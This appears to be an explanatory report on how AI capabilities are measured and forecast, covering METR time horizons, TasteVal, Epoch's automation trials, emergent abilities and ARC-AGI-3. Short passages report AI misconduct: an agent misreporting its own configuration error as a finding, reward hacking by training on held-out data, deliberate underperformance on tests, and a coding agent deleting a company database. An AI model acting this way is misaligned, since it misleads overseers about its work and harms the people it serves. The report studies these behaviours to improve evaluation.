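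When a model passes almost every task, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

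METR published results from a new collection of tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

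The horizon of the best models is now about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of that length and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier cited a doubling time of about seven months, or growth of a little more than threefold a year.

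This is faster than a well-informed forecaster expected. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week.

The exact length of a time horizon is much less certain than the trend. In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons after allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

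The update also tested judgment. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR chose tasks that matter for automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examines that subject, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from it.

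Accounts of the evaluation-design results are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, but also that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, the best models were "clearly below the bar". Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgment. The bar may be a minimum standard of competence, which a design could meet without being useful. Either way, models have improved at designing evaluations but can't yet do it unaided.

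METR can't draw a trend line for this kind of work the way it does for software. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

### A test of choosing experiments

A month before METR's update, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, which seemed to show the opposite about research judgment.

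The eight tasks cover several parts of AI development, such as selecting training text, training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Two agents share each task. The model being tested acts as the researcher, describing an experiment in words, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it, so that the tested model's programming skill can't hide poor choices of experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip, or after 120 hours in total.

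Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts tried each task with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

The main measure compares how much computing the model and the expert need to reach the same score. Suppose the expert takes all 40 hours to reach their final score and the model passes that score after 20. The model's multiplier is then 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score and when the expert first reached it.

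Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval extended below 1, so it may not have beaten the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's score, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The two trends can differ because a model that reaches the expert's score in half the time may improve only a little after that. The first trend is the better guide to how much computing a model would save, and the second to whether it will find something experts would have missed.

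TasteVal and METR's evaluation-design task measure different parts of research. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their tasks easy to check. The problem is fixed, and every experiment returns a score that shows whether the last idea helped. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and no score shows whether they chose well. A model can therefore be better than experts at searching for a solution but worse at choosing which problem to solve.

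A third test supports this explanation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. But Fable 5 is older than Opus 5.5, so part of the difference from TasteVal could be due to the model.

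### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own employees do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which covered five categories of work, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models had to gather context and use tools, much as an employee would. Epoch graded the results with a rubric listing the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

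Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean they had done 65% of the job. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader who read only the report might have believed it, because noticing the mistake would require checking the settings.

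Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. Models generally did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples.

Epoch had already removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, and partly automated it, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult but hides progress, since the average no longer includes the successes. An evaluator who wants to compare models over time should also keep a fixed set of tasks.

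Hong reports that six models fell short of the employee standard in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's Capabilities Index. A high rank on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can do an Epoch employee's work.

A small business can run the same kind of test. The accountant from the earlier sections could give an agent last month's records and ask it to close the books, a job that takes her ten hours. Before seeing any output, she would list about twenty requirements and mark the essential ones, such as paying the right amount of tax. An agent that met all but one requirement would still fail the task if the one it missed was essential. She should also time how long she spends checking and correcting the agent's work. If that takes eight hours, the agent has saved her only two.

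### Limitations that the AI Security Institute proposed to track

Another way to track open-ended abilities is to list what models lack and decide in advance what would count as progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for systems that could automate most mental work. Its researchers interviewed experts, most of whom thought scaling up language models might be enough to produce such systems. Their report identifies eight limitations, and AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* includes six of them.

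Models have improved most on long tasks. When AISI wrote the list, people still did better than models on any task that took more than a few hours, and the trend suggested that models would manage month-long tasks by 2030. GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take about a working week. A working month is two doublings longer, so at METR's latest rate models would reach it in 2027.

Most of the experts also named a lack of original scientific insight. AISI suggested watching for AI-generated hypotheses that prove correct and for papers by AI in leading journals. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so models have clearly passed this point in mathematics. Progress is harder to establish in fields where nobody can check an idea so conclusively. Results from Baig and colleagues suggest that as recently as August, a leading model was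 only slightly better than chance at recognising which safety research was worth doing.

Models remain weak at work that is hard to verify. AISI proposed that winning a competition judged by humans, such as an essay prize, would be a sign of progress. On METR's judgment tasks, which measure this more directly, models have improved at designing evaluations but are below human level at scoring arguments.

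AISI also pointed to messy environments, where an agent has to communicate with people and deal with unexpected obstacles. In one of AISI's examples, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine business, which made no profit. Models have since become better at operating computers, but Epoch's results show that they still fall short on ordinary office work. Mollick's experiment with Fable 5.2 produced a promising business plan, but he ended the experiment before the business had any customers.

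Reliability matters more as tasks get longer because small errors accumulate. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and never corrects one, it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. The best models have become much more consistent on easy questions, as Kelly and colleagues found, although some still guess often when they don't know a fact. RE-Bench and HCAST, two of the tests that AISI suggested for tracking reliability, supplied many of the tasks in METR's older collection. That collection is nearly saturated, so the two tests will be of little use for measuring further progress.

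Progress is hardest to establish for adaptability, the ability to learn on the job. Some of the experts thought that a general replacement for human workers would need continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. AISI suggested watching for when methods that let models change their own weights (their internal numbers) move from the laboratory into everyday use. Keeping written notes is a simpler substitute, but the overgrown rulebook from Mollick's long project shows its limits. Notes let an agent remember a correction, but Fable did not learn which corrections mattered.

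### What can go wrong

It is easier to keep a test from saturating than to fix it afterwards. TasteVal scores its tasks on a continuous scale, and the best achievable score is far above what the experts reached, so the test can still distinguish between models that are better than people. Pass-or-fail tests can't do this once models pass nearly everything. Evaluators should include some tasks that no current model can do, even though these seem wasteful at first.

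Tasks can also be unrealistically clean. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic checks did. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organised to maintain. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has observed that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to complete and to check.

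The commentator Ramez Naam thinks the gap is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons estimated from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

These ratios probably overstate how misleading METR's tests are. The longer horizons were converted from another index, not measured by METR. The company's task times may also be based on employees who know the project, and METR's on newcomers. If those employees are five times as fast, a ten-hour task on METR's scale is a two-hour task on the company's, with no change in what the model can do. A fivefold difference would still explain only part of a 33-fold gap. For a company planning to use a model, trials on its own work are a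 better guide than a published horizon.

Human baselines need as much care as the models' results. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger experts. If so, the longest tasks would have taken typical experts even longer than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

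The result can depend heavily on which experts a model is compared with. TasteVal compares a model's average over six attempts with the best attempt by any expert, which is a demanding standard for the model. A comparison with the average expert would have given Opus 5.5 a larger lead. Evaluators should state which comparison they used and show the individual human results, because "better than experts" could mean either.

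When there is no answer key, the graders become a source of error. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements before settling on final scores, and kept only pairs of proposals that the researchers felt strongly about. Even then, estimated agreement was 77%, so a model that judged as well as a typical researcher would appear to be wrong almost a quarter of the time. The filtering also removes the close decisions on which good judgment might matter most.

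Evaluators can learn how reliable their graders are by having two of them mark the same work separately. They should also mix in human work and hide whether a person or a model produced each piece. If the human work also gets low marks, the task or the rubric may be at fault.

Reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score in a way the task doesn't allow, becomes harder to spot as tasks get longer, because the agent has more opportunities to cheat and leaves a longer record to read. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the final test score from the model acting as researcher and had another model read the full record of every run. People then confirmed each suspected case. The most common violation, training on data reserved for checking progress, accounted for a third of the invalid submissions. None of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra was flagged.

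METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then has several people review them. When an agent gets its score by cheating, an evaluator should count the attempt as a failure but record it separately from other failures. The agent may be able to do the task properly, so the evaluator should close the loophole and run the test again.

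## How a weakness can disappear suddenly

A map of a model's weaknesses can go out of date within weeks, because some weaknesses disappear much faster than general ability rises. This can happen when the model makes fewer errors on a task with many steps, when it gains the one skill it still lacked for a task, when a developer trains it for the task, or when someone finds a setup that brings out an ability it already had. An evaluator who knows which of these could apply to a weakness can judge how easily it could disappear.

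### Many steps that all have to succeed

Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance is about 60%.

| Success per step | Average steps right out of 50 | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 50 steps | Finishes 200 steps |
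|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 35% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 95% | 47.5 | 60% | 7.7% | almost never |
| 98% | 49 | 82% | 36.4% | 2% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 90% | 60.5% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 99% | 95.1% | 82% |

As the agent's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the average number of correct steps in a 50-step task rises gently, from 45 to 49.5. The share of 50-step tasks it finishes stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. The length of task it finishes half the time grows roughly in inverse proportion to its error rate, from about 7 steps to 69.

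A review step can sometimes produce the same gain without a better model. *Current Limitations of LLMs* points out that if a system makes a mistake 10% of the time, a second pass of equal accuracy should catch nine in ten of those mistakes, leaving an error rate of about 1%. This could raise the success rate on a 50-step task from 0.5% to 60%, at about double the cost. But the reviewer has to be able to see what the first pass missed. If it catches only half the mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole task 7.7% of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies often fail the same question, so a second model may help less as a reviewer than this arithmetic suggests.

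### One missing skill

Some jobs need several skills at once. Suppose a job needs three, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at two of them but only 5% of the time at the third. If the skills are independent, the model succeeds at all three 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.5%, of the time. Raising the third skill to 80% would lift the overall success rate to 72%. Perfecting one of the strong skills instead would lift it only to 4.8%.

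A model is much less likely to become able to do a job suddenly if it lacks two of the required skills rather than one. Suppose a job needs three skills and the model has a 5% success rate on two of them. Raising one of those to 80% increases its success rate on all three together from 0.2% to 3.8%, so it still fails at the job almost every time.

In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay on One Useful Thing, Mollick calls the weakest skill a bottleneck and compares it to what the historian Thomas Hughes called a "reverse salient". Hughes noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, and that the whole system could leap forward once somebody solved it.

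Mollick's main example is making slides. For over a year, models had been able to read a book, pick out its main points and plan a presentation. But they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google released an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, that was good enough to draw each slide as a single picture, including the text. Google's NotebookLM could then turn a research report into a polished presentation in almost any style, though users couldn't yet edit the pictures. Mollick gives no success rates, but the example fits the arithmetic, because improving one part made the whole job possible while the reading and planning hardly changed.

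In another of his examples, the system lacked access to some of the data it needed. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (detailed summaries of medical evidence) in two days, work they estimated would have taken people about twelve years. The system couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases. A developer could close that gap by giving the system an email account.

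Some bottlenecks lie outside the model. A model that finds promising drugs ten times faster doesn't shorten clinical trials, which need real patients and time.

### Training aimed at the gap

Developers focus on obvious bottlenecks. Mollick notes that models improved rapidly at mathematics once it became a clear obstacle. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from computer use, where the best agents' scores on the OSWorld benchmark rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance.

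A new kind of training can speed up progress on many tasks at once. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year.

*Current Limitations of LLMs* prompted a debate about how much such gains mean. One reader argued, much as Sutskever does, that labs work towards well-known tests, so a high score is weak evidence of broader ability. The author replied that if a year of attention can fix any weakness, that is important in itself. The reply carries more weight for safety, because a model that has improved only at one dangerous task is still dangerous.

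### Ability that the setup was hiding

A model may already have an ability that its setup doesn't bring out. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and an elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators measured and what the model could have done.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a large jump in scores. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematics problem, and finished the game Pokémon FireRed.

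Between moves, the official software kept only the notes a model chose to write. OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol also kept its earlier reasoning, and condensed its history when that history grew too long. With these changes, Sol's score tripled, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

The model's other achievements were evidence that the test setup was at fault. When a model scores far below its results on similar work, an evaluator should suspect the setup before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

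Tools can also remove a weakness suddenly. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the test, gave its first milestone award of the year to a small open model that solved each game as a programming problem, by writing and running Python. Further training can also bring out abilities without any change to the costly first stage of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which further training produced large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computing.

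A model may also underperform on a test deliberately, so a low score never proves by itself that an ability is absent.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

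Experts can easily misread a persistent failure. For example, GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did the task with a similar design and about three times as many parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model with *N* parameters gets each symbol of an answer right with probability

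p = exp(−(N / c)^α)

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one. This probability rises smoothly as the model grows. But if the answer has *L* symbols and earns credit only when all of them are right, the score is approximately *p* to the power *L*. For a long answer the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, like the 50-step column in the table above.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they scored only exact answers as correct, the models seemed to gain the ability suddenly. When they counted wrong digits in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance. Small tests hide such early progress. If an agent succeeds 0.5% of the time, a test of 100 tasks will show no successes about 60% of the time.

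Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that people had reported on these tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and choosing the right option from a list. They could also create sudden "abilities" in simple image networks by switching to an all-or-nothing rule.

Some people found the paper reassuring. An article from Stanford HAI, a research institute at the university where the three worked, suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. But the paper says only that some reported cases appear to be mirages, and it does not rule out real ones.

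Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. But they argued that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since the score changes only when the right option becomes the model's most probable choice.

For judging harm, however, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails. Someone who gets 45 of 50 steps right in a dangerous laboratory procedure probably ends up with nothing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters to policymakers may be "fundamentally discontinuous". Smooth underlying progress makes the jump easier to predict but no less dangerous.

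### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Snell and colleagues also found that performance on two tests, including MMLU, still jumped when they scored models on the probability given to the right answer. Chance may explain some of these cases.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others had not, with few in between. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

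The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with model size. But the most common result switched from failure to success, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably see a sudden breakthrough. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat a training run. If the same pattern holds for those models, a failure could be partly bad luck, and a later model of similar size might succeed.

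*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed models of five sizes, with ten random starting points for each, and found that an ability appeared suddenly when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for that task. Theory also gives a reason to expect some real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network can't solve unless it has enough layers.

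All these models are tiny by current standards. The studies show that real jumps can happen, but not how many of the jumps in leading models are real.

### Predicting a gain before it arrives

Developers can forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, because loss falls smoothly as computing power and data increase. Scores on particular tasks are harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

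Better experiments have since improved the forecasts of loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (October 2026) found that even models with 4 million parameters follow a predictable curve if researchers try enough training settings. They couldn't fit the curve reliably with 16 settings at each model size, but the fit was accurate with 256. They rely on evidence that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, have the same abilities, but they add that it is often impossible to tell in advance what those abilities will be.

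Partial scores can give an early sign of improvement. Wei and colleagues looked at six tasks with sudden gains and found that, as small models got larger, they gave the right answers steadily higher probability even while their scores were still close to random. However, this didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

Snell and colleagues tried to predict that point. They took models that could only guess at a task and gave them extra training on examples of it. This made the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and more examples moved the point further. They fitted a curve to the shift:

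E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *D* is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Extrapolating the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gave the loss at which an untrained model should gain the ability.

In the best cases, this method predicted a gain that needed four times as much computing as the models used to make the prediction. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites an estimate that training computing has grown three- to fourfold a year, so the method might give about a year's notice. But Snell and colleagues tested it mainly on four abilities that larger models were already known to have. It also assumes that gains come from lower loss in the first stage of training, whereas much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

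A newer method is to monitor a single training run for early signs of an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models to continue patterns they had seen earlier in a text. Before a model could do this, it developed a component that looks back at the previous symbol. The ability followed about 975 training steps later, so the component gave warning of roughly 15% of the run. An alarm based on loss gave only 50 steps' warning.

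Howe then tested the rule, without further changes, on 20 new runs with a different model or language. The ability appeared within the predicted window in 19 of them. To try to break the rule, Howe used an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten models that had no way to gain the ability. A stricter rule, which also required the first traces of the new behaviour, raised no false alarms.

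Changing the training speed also changed the delay between the component appearing and the ability arriving, but the ratio between those two training steps was stable. If the component appears at step 5,000, the ability should arrive at around step 5,950. This is the most carefully tested forecast of a sudden gain so far, but it works only when researchers know what to look for. An evaluator worried about long-range planning would first have to discover what forms inside a model just before planning appears.

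Forecasts of general progress also have a mixed record. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning. Its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as this training took up more of the computing budget. In November 2026, horizons were still growing about as fast.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper. The table shows later results.

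| 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Standard | under 1% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | under 10% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Keeps its reasoning | 100% |

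The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz reports the November scores, along with 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

Elicitation explains part of the rise. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. The standard setup may also have changed a little. Around June, ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to invite models to carry information forward.

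But Astra scored more than six times as high as Sol on the standard setup, so the model itself had also improved. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. A model that keeps only its notes depends heavily on their quality, so precise note-taking may have been the missing skill. OpenAI has not said whether it trained Astra on similar games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

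The gain extended beyond one company. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of an open contest scored 72.56% with a system that anyone can download and run offline.

Earlier versions of the test had also looked very hard until models improved, which gave some warning. A model reached the 85% target on the first version in December 2024, and a year later the best commercial model scored 37.6% on the second (ARC Prize, 2025). It was reasonable to expect that models would eventually do well on the third version, but the speed was a surprise. In July, *Current Limitations of LLMs* listed spatial reasoning as one of the biggest gaps, citing Sol's score. OpenAI published its experiment with the two settings on 29 July, only five weeks before Astra's result.

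### FrontierMath and open problems

Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Accumulating errors partly explain the rise, because a long solution fails if any essential step is wrong. But a small improvement can't produce a rise this large. If every problem were a long chain of equally hard steps, the error rate per step would have to fall about 120-fold, whatever the length of the chain, which means halving every two months for 14 months. Training is the most likely cause of such a fast decline, since software can check mathematical answers and developers had strong reasons to work on them.

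Models improved just as suddenly on unsolved math problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

This count is strict, because a proof with one unrepaired hole resolves nothing. It also rises with the number of attempts. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 of them. A success rate of around 9% is enough to transform a field where one correct proof settles a problem.

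Models were already improving quickly in mathematics, so forecasters had reason to expect better scores, but the effect on famous problems was harder to foresee. As recently as July, the commenter mentioned earlier treated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as too much to expect.

### Telling fragile gaps from stubborn ones

An evaluator can test a gap for each of these causes before the next model arrives.

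| Possible cause | What to try | Sign that the gap is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Errors add up | Score every step separately | Nearly all steps succeed, and the failures are scattered |
| One skill is missing | Have a person do the weakest part | The model completes everything else |
| Nobody has trained for the task | Ask whether software could create and mark thousands of examples | It could, and a developer would profit from it |
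| The setup hides the ability | Raise the effort, add tools, keep the reasoning and allow more attempts | The score rises sharply, or a rare attempt succeeds |

By these standards, models' weakness at reading analog clocks looks like it could disappear suddenly. Stanford HAI reports that the best model read them correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Reading clocks is a single skill, and a program could draw millions of clocks and grade the answers, so developers have lacked only a strong reason to do this.

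Progress on housework has been much slower. In the same report, robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks on a simulated test of handling objects but at only 12% of real household tasks. A simulator can reset a scene thousands of times an hour and score each attempt, whereas someone has to tidy a real kitchen between attempts, and no two kitchens are alike. Robots lack several of the skills housework requires, so improving one doesn't produce a sudden jump in their success rate.

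Learning from experience is another persistent weakness. Mollick wrote in December 2025 that reading, mathematics and reasoning had advanced quickly but memory had improved very little. Seven months later, *Current Limitations of LLMs* described memory systems that garbled data, left out what mattered and kept old assumptions despite new evidence. Learning from experience is hard to train because the value of a lesson may not become clear until weeks after the model learns it. But many jobs depend on this skill, so if a developer finds a way to train it, many other gaps could close at the same time.

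## Why an uneven profile matters for safety

Two models with the same average ability can pose very different risks. One might be fairly good at everything, while the other is excellent at breaking into computers but very poor at planning. Which is more dangerous depends largely on whether people work alongside the model and whether it can try again after failing.

### Visible failures are poor reassurance

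In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The company planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Yet in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra failed at least once on about one in six families of easy questions. A user who saw it miscount the objects in a picture could infer almost nothing about its skill at hacking.

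Coey calls judging AI by its worst mistakes "closer to the opposite of caution". If abilities are very uneven, a model whose worst performance matches a person's will already be far above human level on average, so anyone who waits for the silly mistakes to stop before taking precautions will take them too late.

An average score can also hide a severe risk. *DeepSight* (2026) rated 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk and found that the overall safety scores were within about 13 points of each other. But no model came first on more than two of the nine risks, and a model with a top overall score could still show a critical risk on one of them.

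The combination of strengths and weaknesses also matters. Morris and colleagues contrast a model that is persuasive but gets facts wrong with one that is good at attacking computers and easy to talk out of its safeguards. The first could mislead its users, while the second could help a criminal, so they need different precautions.

### Skill without an understanding of the situation

A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field may have too little common sense to use that skill safely. It might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend.

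Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes an accident that fits this pattern. A coding agent deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. When the owner asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and hadn't understood the command. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it only after being asked to explain. The hosting company later restored the data.

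A less skilled agent might not have got far enough to do this damage. But one accident can't show that uneven models have more accidents than even ones, and a careful person with the same access could have made the same mistake.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

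Suppose two models each control a saw that should cut boards to 20 cm. The first always cuts them to 23 cm. The second cuts half of them to 17 cm and half to 23 cm. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

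In tests on models from 2025, errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or acted. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks had definite right answers, so the results provide little evidence about hidden goals.

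Incoherent errors, which vary from run to run, are easy to reduce when a model only gives advice. If a model's measurements of a board scatter around the right length, someone can ask for many measurements and cut the board to their average. Averaging doesn't help when the model acts on each run, for example by cutting the board itself or deleting a database.

### What people infer from a peak

Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model do something brilliant may overestimate its weakest abilities and stop checking its work. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested a similar idea with school mathematics problems in *Human Learning about AI*. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right and did no worse on those people found harder. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, although they expected a smaller drop than for a person.

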